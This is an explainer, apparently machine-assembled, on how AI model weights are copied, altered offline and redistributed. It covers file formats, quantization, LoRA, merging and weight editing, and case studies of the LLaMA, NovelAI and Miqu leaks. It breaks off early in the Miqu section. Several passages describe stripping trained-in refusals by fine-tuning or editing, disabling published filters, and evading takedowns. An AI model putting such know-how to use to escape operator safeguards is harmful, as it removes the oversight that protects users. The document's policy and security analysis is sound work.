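# Copying AI model weights: how models are taken, altered offline and turned into new systems

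## What a copied model contains and what can be done with it offline

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is stored as ordinary computer files. Nearly all the data in these files is weights, the numbers learned in training that the model uses to turn input text into output. Some developers keep the files on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. A model's operator is the organisation that runs it and controls access to it.

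Model files can be copied like any other files. Whoever holds a copy can run the model and change it without the operator knowing or being able to stop it. Much legitimate work depends on this. A clinic can keep patient records on its own machines, and a small research group can adapt a model to a minority language that no large company serves. This also makes the theft of an unpublished model serious. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) says a competitor who stole one could reuse it at "negligible marginal cost", but that is too strong for the largest models, which need expensive hardware to run.

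### What the files hold

To run a model, a computer needs the weights, a description of the architecture and a tokenizer. The architecture description gives the number of layers, their sizes and the order of the calculations. The tokenizer splits text into short pieces, called tokens, and gives each one a number that the model can calculate with. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, has 116.8 billion weights in 36 layers and a tokenizer with 201,088 entries. The architecture description has to be exact. Each layer of gpt-oss-120b uses an unconventional version of a standard function, and software that applied the textbook version to the same weights would give different results.

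A widely used format called GGUF packs all of this into one file. According to the ggml software project's specification, the file opens with a short header and a list of labelled facts about the model, which must include the name of its architecture. An index then gives the name, dimensions, number format and position of every block of weights, and the weights themselves follow. Other formats spread the same contents over a folder of smaller files. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* describes another item, the chat template, which records the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's turn in the conversations the model trained on.

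A thief who obtained only the raw weights might still be able to work out the model's structure. Serving software stores weights in memory in large, contiguous, predictable blocks, and Jain and colleagues argue that this regularity would let an attacker work out where each layer begins and what shape it has. They are arguing for a defence they designed, but they can cite an earlier attack, Hermes, which rebuilt a neural network without loss from the traffic between a computer's main processor and its graphics processor (GPU).

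Nearly all such files leave out the training data and training code, but the model runs without them because the weights are the result of training. Bengio and colleagues say this omission is why most models called "open source" are only open-weight. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs to train gpt-oss-120b, or about 240 years on a single one. The finished file takes up 60.8 GiB (about 65 GB) and runs on one GPU with 80 GB of memory. Without the data and code, the holder of a copy cannot repeat the training or check what went into it, but can still use the model and train it further.

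A model's file size in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) gives the size of a Meta model with 70 billion weights as 140 GB at 16 bits per weight and 35 GB at 4 bits. A network link that carries 1 gigabit per second can transfer the larger file in about 19 minutes and the smaller one in under five, though it will take longer if it also carries other traffic. Either file fits on a portable drive.

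### A stored copy is inert

An inert copy is a stored copy of a model's files that is not running, so it takes no action and sends no signal to the operator. Because it does not change over time, the holder can leave it on a disk for years and decide later when to use it and how to alter it.

The holder can also duplicate the file before each experiment. If a change ruins the model, the holder loses only the computing time and can start again from the original. By contrast, every attempt to talk a hosted model out of a refusal passes through the operator's servers, where staff or software may notice the pattern and close the account. Bengio and colleagues add that attackers may use open-weight models to look for weaknesses in similar closed ones, so a copy can also be used to prepare an attack on another model.

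Rules that apply only after harm occurs fit stolen models poorly. California's frontier AI law, whose definitions CounselStack reproduces, counts the exfiltration of a frontier model's weights (their removal from a protected system without permission) as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a stolen model sits on a disk for three years, the clause does not apply until someone uses the model and a person is injured or killed as a result.

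### What the operator loses and what the copy keeps

Operators protect hosted models with two kinds of safeguards. Server-side safeguards are programs and procedures separate from the model: filters on its inputs and outputs, logs, request limits and account bans. Trained-in safeguards are behaviours that training has put into the weights, such as refusing to help with a crime, so they are the only safeguards included in a copy.

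A stolen model runs without the operator's filters, because they were never in the stolen files. Developers sometimes publish filters to accompany an open-weight model, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call them trivial for a user with access to the model to disable. The operator also has no logs of how the copy is used. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, point out that a developer who cannot see how a model is used can neither detect patterns of abuse nor trace a particular misuse to its source. Only the holder's hardware limits the number of requests, and a ban has no effect because there is no account to close. If the operator's servers add a hidden mark to generated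 text or images so that others can recognise them as AI-made, a local copy's output lacks that mark.

The operator also loses the power to correct or withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version for every user of the service. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. A hosting site can delete its own copy of a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual misusers, but anyone who has already stored the files keeps them. Honest users are affected too, because a developer's fix for a flaw in an open-weight model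 reaches only those who choose to install it.

A copied model keeps all of the original's abilities. It also keeps the safeguards trained into it, at least at first. For example, OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to refuse requests such as those for illicit advice, and a freshly downloaded copy refuses them by default. OpenAI also trained the models to rank their instructions, with the "system" message at the top, above what the user types. The company running a hosted product writes that message, but whoever holds a local copy writes it themselves.

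A model's refusals are stored as numbers in a file, and whoever holds the file can change them. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make the job difficult. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which ordinary, harmless training data had this effect.

### Ways to change a copy

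Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so the software divides the weights into small blocks, stores one scale factor for each block and rounds every weight to the nearest of the 16 levels. The rounding loses some accuracy. The gpt-oss models store most of their weights in 4.25 bits each, including a quarter of a bit for the scale factors. Reducing a 70-billion-weight Llama model from 16 bits to 8 halved the disk space and memory it needs, and NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 70B Instruct FP8* page reports that the smaller version also ran 1.5 times as fast on an H100. Quantization adds no new behaviour, but it lets a copyist run the model on cheaper machines.

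Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small dataset to change its behaviour. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. The software feeds the model an example, measures how far its predictions were from the desired text, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. It repeats this many times. MBZUAI's *Closing the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning* (2026) describes the method as effective but often impractical because of the computing it requires. Much of the difficulty is memory, because the machine must hold the weights, the latest correction for each weight and running averages of earlier corrections, often storing the corrections and averages in a more precise number format that takes up more space. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that full fine-tuning usually takes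 about ten times as many processors as running the same model.

Low-rank fine-tuning, usually called LoRA, avoids most of that expense. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, guessed that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model. A model's weights are stored in large tables called matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix W, with d rows and k columns, frozen and trains two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k). Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the altered model uses W + BA wherever the original used W. The rank, r, limits how complicated the change can be. Training begins with B at zero, so the altered model starts out identical to the original.

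Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, which makes 67.1 million weights. At rank 16, B has 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 entries and A has the same number. LoRA therefore trains 262,144 numbers instead of 67.1 million, or about 0.4%. The reduction can be larger for a whole model. Hu and colleagues applied LoRA at rank 4 to some of the matrices in GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. This cut the file saved for each new task from 350 GB to 35 MB and memory use during training from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. After training, the holder can add BA into W once and store the sum as an ordinary model that runs at the original speed, or pass on the 35 MB file alone to anybody who already has the base model.

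Researchers have disagreed about whether so small a change can match full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models and found no difference in performance on small and medium-sized datasets, provided that the trainer applied LoRA to all the layers and chose the settings well. LoRA fell behind when the dataset held more information than the thin matrices could absorb. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* guide, written to help others reproduce the result, estimates that LoRA takes about 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning, so it saves much more memory than computation. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) examined the altered matrices and found that the two methods leave very different structures behind, which is a reason not to treat two models as equivalent just because their scores agree. For someone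 who wants a copy to do one particular job, the score probably matters more. The first models that outsiders built from Meta's LLaMA in 2023 cost only hundreds of dollars.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models that share an architecture, usually because they were fine-tuned from the same base. The simplest method averages the models' weights position by position. Another takes the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base and adds it to a second fine-tuned model, to try to combine their skills. LoRA makes this easy, since a holder can subtract one BA and add another. Merging needs no training data or training run, only enough memory to hold the weights. The results are hard to predict, so the merged model has to be tested. A model made by altering or combining the weights of existing models, by merging or any other method, is called a derivative model.

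Direct editing changes chosen weights by formula. The editor first finds which weights matter for a behaviour, for example by comparing the model's internal activity on two contrasting sets of prompts, and then calculates new values for those weights in a single step. This takes little computing or data, but the editor must understand where to look. Tse and colleagues list weight editing, alongside fine-tuning, among the ways to remove a labelling mechanism that a developer has built into the weights.

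### What limits a copyist

Hardware is the most obvious constraint. A running model needs memory for more than its weights, and Lenovo Press' *Lenovo LLM Sizing Guide* adds 20% as a rule of thumb. By that rule, the 70-billion-weight model needs 168 GB at 16 bits, or three 80 GB GPUs, while the 4-bit version needs 42 GB and fits on one. Leading models are far larger, with upwards of a trillion weights according to Thinking Machines Lab. A trillion weights would need 600 GB at 4 bits, or eight such GPUs. Running the model at 16 bits would take thirty GPUs, and full fine-tuning would take ten times that, about 300. A criminal group could rent eight GPUs without much difficulty, but renting 300 would cost more and be harder to do quietly.

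Tse and colleagues conclude that, for the largest open-weight models, the risk of malicious alteration comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes both expertise and computing power. Quantization and LoRA weaken this conclusion somewhat, and so does the ease of sharing an altered model. Once one competent group has altered a model and posted it, others can download it without knowing how the alteration was done.

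A copied model may also come without the software that made it useful. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to search the web, run Python code and call other programs, but the models can only write requests for these actions, and separate software has to carry them out. OpenAI warns that users must also follow the models' conversation format to get the best performance, which includes deleting the model's earlier reasoning from later turns. It published a guide and working code for both the tools and the format. Someone who stole the weights of an unpublished model would have to work out the format and recreate the software, and until then the model would probably perform worse for them than for the operator's customers.

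Finally, a copied model becomes outdated. The gpt-oss models learned from text that ends in June 2024, so their weights contain nothing later, although a search tool can supply newer facts. Competition from newer models makes a copy outdated sooner. Advanced open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). If that gap holds, a thief who takes a leading closed model gains an advantage of several months over people who wait for a free download. This is a real argument against treating theft as the main danger, but the copy keeps its abilities after the thief's lead is gone. A model that can help with a cyberattack today can help with the same attack in three years, when it will also be cheaper to run and easier to alter.

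### How copies arise

Copies reach new holders by several routes:

- **Publication:** the developer posts the weights for download, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.
- **Leak by a recipient:** a researcher, tester or customer who received the files with permission passes them on without it.
- **Intrusion:** an outsider breaks into the operator's network, or into rented machines on which the model runs, and sends the weights out.
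- **Insider:** an employee or contractor with access to the files takes a copy.
- **Extraction from a device:** someone pulls the files out of a phone or another product that contains the model.

Distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of another, is not on the list because it reproduces abilities without copying any weights.

Publication accounts for far more copies than all other routes. People fear those other routes more because the weights are valuable than because many thefts have been recorded. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what mattered most for AI security, and the top priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Yet Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The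 2022 leak of image models from the company NovelAI seems to conflict with that statement, and a careful thief of an inert copy would leave little evidence.

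## The LLaMA leak of 2023 and the models built from it

Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023 and sent the complete files to researchers who applied for them. A week later the files were on the public internet, and nobody had needed to break into Meta's network to leak them. By the end of March, outsiders had run LLaMA on laptops and trained it into two well-known chatbots for a few hundred dollars each.

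The LLaMA models had 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Meta reported that the 13-billion version beat OpenAI's far larger GPT-3 on most tests, and that the largest was competitive with the best models of the time. Those results are weak by current standards, but in early 2023 the public could not download anything as good.

### From an application form to a torrent

Applicants for Meta's *LLaMA* had to fill in a Google form. Meta reviewed applications case by case and accepted academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories, all under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Approved applicants received an email with a signed link, a web address containing a code that proves permission, which they used to download the weights and the tokenizer. After the download, only the licence restricted how they used the files.

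A user called "llamanon" posted a torrent of the models on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on 3 March, or late on 2 March according to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*. A torrent lets people share files without a central server, because everyone who downloads the files also sends pieces of them to others. The same day, someone opened a pull request, a public proposal to change a project's files, on Meta's LLaMA page on the code-hosting site GitHub. The request, titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently", would have added the torrent to the official instructions beside the application form.

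Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer who had the official version of LLaMA, compared it with the leaked files for The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* and found that they matched. The leaker had left in a personal identifier that Meta could have used to trace them, though Analytics India Magazine saw no sign of action in the first few days.

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, noticed that the torrent included the leaker's own download link, which still worked. In *llama-dl*, published under the name shawwn, he shared a short script that used the link to download all four models, 235 GB in total, in 98 minutes. A couple of hours later, Meta shut off the link, the only part of the distribution it could disable. Presser copied the files to a commercial storage service and pointed the script there instead.

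### Takedown requests as a remedy

Meta then asked websites to remove the files. On 6 March it sent requests to Hugging Face, where users had posted copies. In *Legal issue(s)*, a notice on one of the affected pages, osanseviero wrote that Meta considered the material an "unauthorized distribution" and asked the page's owner and Meta to discuss the matter in public. Hugging Face complied, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, warned users not to upload LLaMA's weights, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

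Two weeks later, in a notice to GitHub dated 20 March, Meta (2023) demanded the removal of Presser's script under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law that lets a copyright owner require a website to take down infringing material. More than a hundred users had copied his project, and Meta alleged that most of these copies infringed too, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403 projects in the network. The projects contained instructions for downloading LLaMA, while the weights were stored elsewhere.

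Takedown requests failed to recall the copies because they work only on a host that someone can identify and that obeys the relevant law. A torrent has no such host, so anyone can assemble a complete copy as long as a few people keep sharing the files. A request to Hugging Face does not affect those people or remove copies saved on private disks.

It is also doubtful that copyright covers a model's weights, because copyright protects human expression and a training program produces the weights automatically. Users can dispute a takedown notice, and GitHub promises in its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* to restore the material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner goes to court. Presser's page may have returned to GitHub this way, and anyone can read it there today.

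The requests did affect people with a reputation or a business to protect. Meta's objections made it risky for a company or a university to post LLaMA openly, and the teams behind the two best-known derivatives adjusted their plans to suit the licence. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article on the leak, noted the irony that bad actors would use the leaked files while conscientious researchers kept to Meta's rules. This pattern has lasted. In 2026, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*, a legal notice from Meta led one software project to delete the Llama derivatives it had published.

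### What Meta and its critics said

Meta did not deny the leak or change its approach. A spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but that the release strategy still balanced "responsibility and openness". The company also said it would keep sharing its research, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023).

Critics mostly expected fraud. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution said that LLaMA had ended up in the worst position possible, still relatively closed to the general public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that each additional model in circulation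 was another chance for someone to discover a dangerous ability that nobody had yet found.

Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that if researchers leaked what companies shared with them in good faith, companies would trust them less and share less.

### LLaMA on ordinary computers

At first, most people who downloaded the leaked files could do little with them. LLaMA was a raw model that continued whatever text it received, and early users found that even the smallest version needed close to 30 GB of GPU memory. Existing compression software soon reduced the memory requirement enough for that version to run on a single gaming card.

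On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that could run LLaMA on a computer's main processor, without a GPU. He rewrote the model's calculations in C and C++ and used no other software libraries. Quantization to 4 bits cut the smallest LLaMA from about 13.4 GB to about 3.4 GB, which fits in the memory of a cheap laptop. Within days people were running LLaMA on phones. The programmer Simon Willison had the 13-billion-parameter version working on a MacBook.

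Other programmers then improved llama.cpp. One contributor, Justine (2023), described a change that let it use the weights directly from the file on disk, through an operating-system function called mmap, instead of first copying them all into memory. This shortened the wait before the model began to answer. Like llama.cpp as a whole, the change helped everyone who had a copy of the weights, whether or not Meta had approved their access. The program contained no weights, and Justine instructed new users to request them from Meta, although many people had surely downloaded leaked copies instead.

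The software was written for one model but now runs most families of open-weight models. Many popular programs for using models at home depend on it, and its developers also created the GGUF file format.

### Alpaca: a chatbot recipe for under $600

LLaMA needed further training to follow instructions. *Alpaca*, by Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, describes how a Stanford team trained the 7-billion-parameter version to do so in March 2023. The team gave 175 human-written pairs of instructions and answers as examples to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model available over the internet, and had it produce more. This gave them 52,000 demonstrations for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA on the demonstrations took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 data-centre GPUs and cost less than $100.

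The five student authors then compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which answer. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The test was small and judged by the model's own makers, and Taori and colleagues acknowledged that its scale and diversity might be limited. They also reported that Alpaca stated falsehoods fluently and gave the wrong city as the capital of Tanzania. Stanford withdrew the public demonstration in less than a week, citing its cost and weak content filters.

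The team published the data and the training recipe but held back the altered weights while it asked Meta for guidance. Anyone who already had LLaMA could repeat the recipe cheaply, so the delay made little practical difference to them. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reported that more than 2,400 users had copied the project's code by 2 April. One former student, Eric J. Wang, had already published a version that used low-rank fine-tuning and, according to its project page, could run on a Raspberry Pi, a $55 credit-card-sized computer.

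### Vicuna and its delta weights

On 30 March a group from several universities released Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the group trained it for one day on eight A100s, using about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on the website ShareGPT. The group reduced the cost from around $1,000 to about $300 by using spot instances, which are spare machines that a cloud company rents out cheaply and may take back at short notice, and software that resumed the training after each interruption.

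LMSYS had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, grade the answers of five chatbots to 80 questions. Vicuna's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's, and LMSYS advertised "90% ChatGPT quality" in its announcement. The group called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 was poor at judging mathematics and code. The result is weak evidence of Vicuna's quality, but it does show how good a cheap derivative seemed in 2023.

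LLaMA's licence created a problem for anyone who wanted to publish such a model. Vicuna's weights were LLaMA's weights with adjustments, so posting them would have given the public most of what Meta had restricted. The group's solution, which FastChat, its software project, documents, was to publish delta weights: the difference between the two models at every position. If a certain weight was 0.120 in LLaMA and 0.117 in Vicuna, the published file contained −0.003. In general,

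delta = Vicuna − LLaMA, and so Vicuna = LLaMA + delta.

The delta could not run as a chatbot on its own, because it contained only small corrections to LLaMA's weights. A user needed a copy of LLaMA in a matching format and a script that added the two files together. Unlike the small files that low-rank fine-tuning produces, the delta had an entry for every weight in the model, so rebuilding the 13-billion-parameter version took about 60 GB of system RAM, or less with a slower method that used the disk.

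This arrangement respected the licence, since the group handed out only its own changes, but it did not keep Vicuna from people with leaked copies. The leaked files were identical to the approved ones, so the script worked equally well with either, and compliance was left to users. The group stopped using the method on 22 June, when it published a version of Vicuna with the delta already added. From 1 August it built on Llama 2, the successor that Meta had released under a much looser licence.

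### Making the base against altering it

Meta used 82,432 A100 GPU-hours to train the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The Stanford team modified it in three hours on eight A100s, which is 24 GPU-hours.

82,432 ÷ 24 ≈ 3,400

Training the original LLaMA took about 3,400 times as much computing as altering it to make Alpaca. For Vicuna, the ratio was about 700. LMSYS's table lists 135,000 GPU-hours for training the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, and altering it took eight GPUs for a day, or 192 GPU-hours. Vicuna's ratio is lower, as expected, because its makers trained a larger model on far more text than Alpaca's did.

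The figure of 3,400 covers only processor time. Alpaca's demonstrations cost about five times as much as its training. Meta's run would have cost about $340,000 at the rate the Stanford team paid, roughly $4 per GPU-hour. That is about 570 times Alpaca's total cost of $600.

Developers run many experiments and have failed attempts before a model's final training run. *A Full Accounting of Models' GPU Use*, an article on research by Jacob Morrison, Noah A. Smith and Emma Strubell, puts development at 82% of the GPU-hours behind one family of open models. If the same share held for the smallest LLaMA, it would have taken about 458,000 GPU-hours in total, about 19,000 times as many as Alpaca's training. Meta's actual share may have been higher or lower, and these figures don't include salaries. The Stanford team's $600 figure also leaves out its salaries and failed attempts.

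Alpaca and Vicuna each drew on a second expensive system besides LLaMA, and neither project's budget shows what that system cost to build. The Stanford team used an OpenAI model to generate Alpaca's demonstrations and paid the company's retail price. The Vicuna group collected conversations with a different OpenAI model that other people had already posted.

The ratio also doesn't show where a derivative's abilities come from. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of Alpaca's authors, told The Stanford Daily that "much of the observed performance of Alpaca comes from LLaMA" and that the base model remained the bottleneck. Fine-tuning taught LLaMA to respond to a question with an answer, but most of the knowledge in the answer was already there. The fine-tuning cost $600, hundreds of times less than LLaMA itself, but it would have achieved very little without a copy of LLaMA, so the copy matters much more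 than the fine-tuning method.

### How much depended on the leak

The gated release would probably have produced both Alpaca and Vicuna without the leak. Their makers worked at universities, and Meta had set up its application form for people like them. The Stanford team behind Alpaca wrote openly to Meta about its plans, which suggests that it wasn't using an illicit copy. The timing also suggests that the leak can hardly have been decisive. "As soon as the LLaMA model came out, the race was on," said Douwe Kiela, an adjunct professor at Stanford, and Alpaca appeared less than three weeks after LLaMA's announcement.

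Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, turned the 13-billion-parameter model into a chatbot on the messaging service Discord, where users prompted it to produce hate speech. This episode best matched the critics' fears, but Ortega may not have needed the torrent. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that he said his copy was a legitimate download.

The leak gave the LLaMA files to hobbyists, independent programmers and others outside the institutions that Meta recognised, so llama.cpp and the Vicuna delta had many more users than approved researchers alone could have provided. Those users made much of the quick progress on home computers. Gerganov could have written llama.cpp with an approved copy, but so many volunteers would probably not have tested and improved it if each had first needed Meta's permission.

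Meta released *Llama 2* on 18 July 2023. Its web page offered the models to "individuals, creators, researchers and businesses of all sizes", and the licence allowed most commercial use. If Meta would have done this anyway, the leak brought general access forward by about four and a half months. The effect was larger if enthusiasm for the leaked model helped persuade Meta, which is plausible. But Meta's managers had their own reasons to favour openness, and its chief AI scientist had described open models as important to the company's commercial success. Other groups were also working on substitutes. In April, the company Together AI had begun a public reconstruction of LLaMA's training data.

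### Was it harmful?

In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg dated 6 June (U.S. Senate, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley argued that Meta had been reckless because it should have expected the leak and had put few protections into the model. They noted that LLaMA wrote a note in which a fraudster poses as someone's son and asks for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. They also pointed out that Meta, unlike the operator of a hosted model, could not respond to abuse by updating the model. They accepted that open models help researchers find and fix weaknesses, and that keeping all AI inside a few companies would harm competition.

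Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, doubted that the leak would cause the damage people feared. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, written days after the leak, they observed that slightly weaker models had been free to download for years with no documented malicious use outside research. They argued that text is already easy to produce. Spammers mainly struggle to find the few people who will fall for a scam, and propagandists to reach and persuade an audience, so a machine that writes more text helps with neither problem. They proposed that people lower their estimate of the risk if no reports of malicious use appeared over the next few months.

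The senators' letter is a reasonable place to apply that test, because the senators had good reason to collect examples and three months to do it. They cited two that involved LLaMA. People had used it to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating service Tinder, and Stanford had taken down its Alpaca demonstration after it gave false and troubling answers. Their more serious cases, such as pornographic fakes and malicious software, involved Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT. This gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, but Meta had no logs of local copies, so a careful fraudster would have left little to report. After July the question became almost impossible to answer, because a criminal could download Llama 2 instead.

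On this evidence, the leak did modest harm and modest good. It helped university research less than its admirers suggest, because researchers could already get access to the model. Amateurs and independent developers benefited most clearly. The evidence does not show how risky a leak of a stronger model would be. Presser, who did as much as anyone to spread LLaMA, defended his decision by arguing that it was not yet dangerous, but he conceded that a model might be dangerous within ten years.

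Biderman's fear that companies would become more secretive did not come true at Meta. The company published the weights of each Llama generation from July 2023 until April 2025. Willison (2026) reported that it had returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model under a standard licence that lets anyone alter it and pass it on.

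## Two commercial models leaked: NovelAI in 2022 and Miqu in 2024

Two other leaks exposed models that companies had built to sell, unlike LLaMA, which Meta gave to researchers. In October 2022 an intruder broke into the systems of NovelAI, a subscription website, and within days people were running its new image generator at home. In January 2024 an employee of a customer of Mistral, a French AI company, published a Mistral language model that became known as Miqu. Both companies had made their models by further training somebody else's open-weight model.

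### The NovelAI breach

Anlatan, the US company that owns NovelAI, first sold AI help with writing stories. On 3 October 2022 it added image generation, using a version of the open-weight image generator Stable Diffusion that it had trained on anime-style pictures. Three days later, according to Japanese press reports, NovelAI's Twitter account announced that someone had hacked Anlatan's GitHub repository and leaked source code. In December the Japanese press was still reporting that nobody had explained how the intruder got in.

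The announcement, as the press reported it, mentioned code but not weights, though the files in circulation contained both. The anonymous *NAI Quick Start Guide*, posted on 14 October, put the first part of the leak at about 52 GB, of which users needed only 4.75 GB to make pictures. The leak included a "full" model, a "curated" one meant to avoid sexual images, and several small add-on networks.

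Anlatan confirmed that its model was among the leaked material. In a takedown notice dated 30 November, which GitHub (2022) published, the company complained that a user was distributing "our model and development code" for the second time. It added that the user had copied its "backend infrastructure", a program called hydra, from a private repository. The signatory swore to the notice's accuracy under penalty of perjury, which makes it better evidence than a social media post.

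The public record therefore shows that someone broke into Anlatan's repository and that Anlatan's weights leaked. The company did not explicitly say in either statement that the intruder took the weights from that repository. This is by far the most likely explanation, since the code and the weights appeared together, but it is an inference.

### How users checked the leaked files

Anyone can put a famous name on a file, so the people who downloaded the leak wanted to know whether it was really the paid product. They could test this by trying to reproduce the paid product's pictures. An image generator of this kind starts from random noise, determined by a number called the seed, and removes the noise in steps until a picture appears. Two computers using the same weights, prompt, seed and settings should produce nearly the same picture, while a different model would turn the same noise into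 a different picture.

The standard check became known as "Hello Asuka", after an anime character. Someone used the paid service to draw Asuka sitting cross-legged on a chair, with seed 2870305590 and 28 steps, and shared the picture and the settings. Others entered the same settings on their own machines. The *NAI Quick Start Guide* told readers to expect a picture "95-100% identical" to the shared one.

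The first attempts did not match. aiamiauthor (2022), in *NovelAI Tutorial*, kept a dated log of the work, which began on 8 October with a comparison of the paid service's picture and two from the leaked files. Users found that they had to reproduce several things that the website did out of sight:

- The website could add the words "masterpiece, best quality" to a customer's prompt.
- It shifted the seed by 31337 for some sampling methods, which are the procedures for removing noise.
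- It read the prompt from the second-to-last layer of the part of the model that interprets text, where ordinary Stable Diffusion used the last.

NovelAI said in a blog post that it had experimented with that layer because, when it trained on the last layer, a prompt for a character in a red dress tended to turn her hair and eyes red as well.

By 9 October, three days after the announcement, the full model matched under the simplest sampling method. It also matched under a second method once the users had added the seed shift. The curated model still worked only partly, and aiamiauthor noted that every type of graphics card gave a slightly different result.

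Anonymous people ran this test informally and judged the pictures by eye. It is still convincing for the full model, because a different model would be very unlikely to produce the same pose and composition by chance. The test also shows that the missing software gave Anlatan little protection. The intruder's files did not reproduce the service at first, but volunteers closed most of the gap in a couple of days, partly because they could query the real service and compare results.

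The hardware requirements were low. The guide listed graphics cards from about 2014 onwards and gave special settings for those with 2 GB of memory or less. Its page had more than 350,000 views when an archive saved it. The guide also warned readers to choose a download link they trusted, because model files in the format of the time could contain hidden code that ran when a user opened them.

### Takedowns, merges and an official release

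Anlatan went after the distributors. Its November notice to GitHub listed the offending project and 23 copies of it that other users had made. An anonymous post headed *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* ("suspected copyright infringement") reproduced two further notices, which Anlatan had apparently sent to Google on 12 November. They concerned notebooks, pages of ready-to-run code on Google's servers, that distributed "leaked checkpoint" files. (A checkpoint is a saved set of weights.)

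Some of the company's critics had little sympathy. Anlatan had trained its model on pictures from Danbooru, a website where users repost artists' work, often without permission. Danbooru had publicly disowned the project. One reply to the anonymous post asked whether Anlatan's use of the pictures was also piracy.

The poster mainly alleged that Anything V3, a popular free anime model, was derived from the leak, and claimed that the model's publisher had confessed. Other users dismissed the post as spam, and the notices it quoted were about copies of the leaked files, not Anything V3. It is plausible that Anything V3 came from the leak, but this evidence doesn't establish it.

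The maker of another image model gave a more candid account in the discussion *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base*, started by a user who wanted to avoid building on the leak by accident. The maker replied that the leaked model was not the base but could have come in through other models merged into it. "Can't confirm it because I forgot which models I merged it with," the maker wrote. Remaking the current model would have cost too much, but the maker promised to use only models from outside the "leaked" category next time.

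Merging can spread a leaked model without anyone intending it. If someone averages the leaked model equally with a clean one, half of every weight comes from the leak. After a second equal merge with a clean model the share is a quarter, and after a third it is an eighth. Each person who makes a merge may know only which models they combined, and a takedown notice that describes the original file may not cover the merged model.

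The model was NovelAI's newest product, three days old, when it was stolen in October 2022. NovelAI published the full model itself 22 months later, on a release page from August 2024, describing it as "our oldest anime model". It allowed research and personal use but not commercial use. By then the company was selling newer models, and the old one was probably worth little to a competitor.

### Miqu: a customer's copy goes public

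On or about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted miqu-1-70b, a language model with 70 billion weights, on Hugging Face. An anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link to it on 4chan that day, according to VentureBeat. According to its Hugging Face page, the model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered whether the name stood for "MIstral QUantized".

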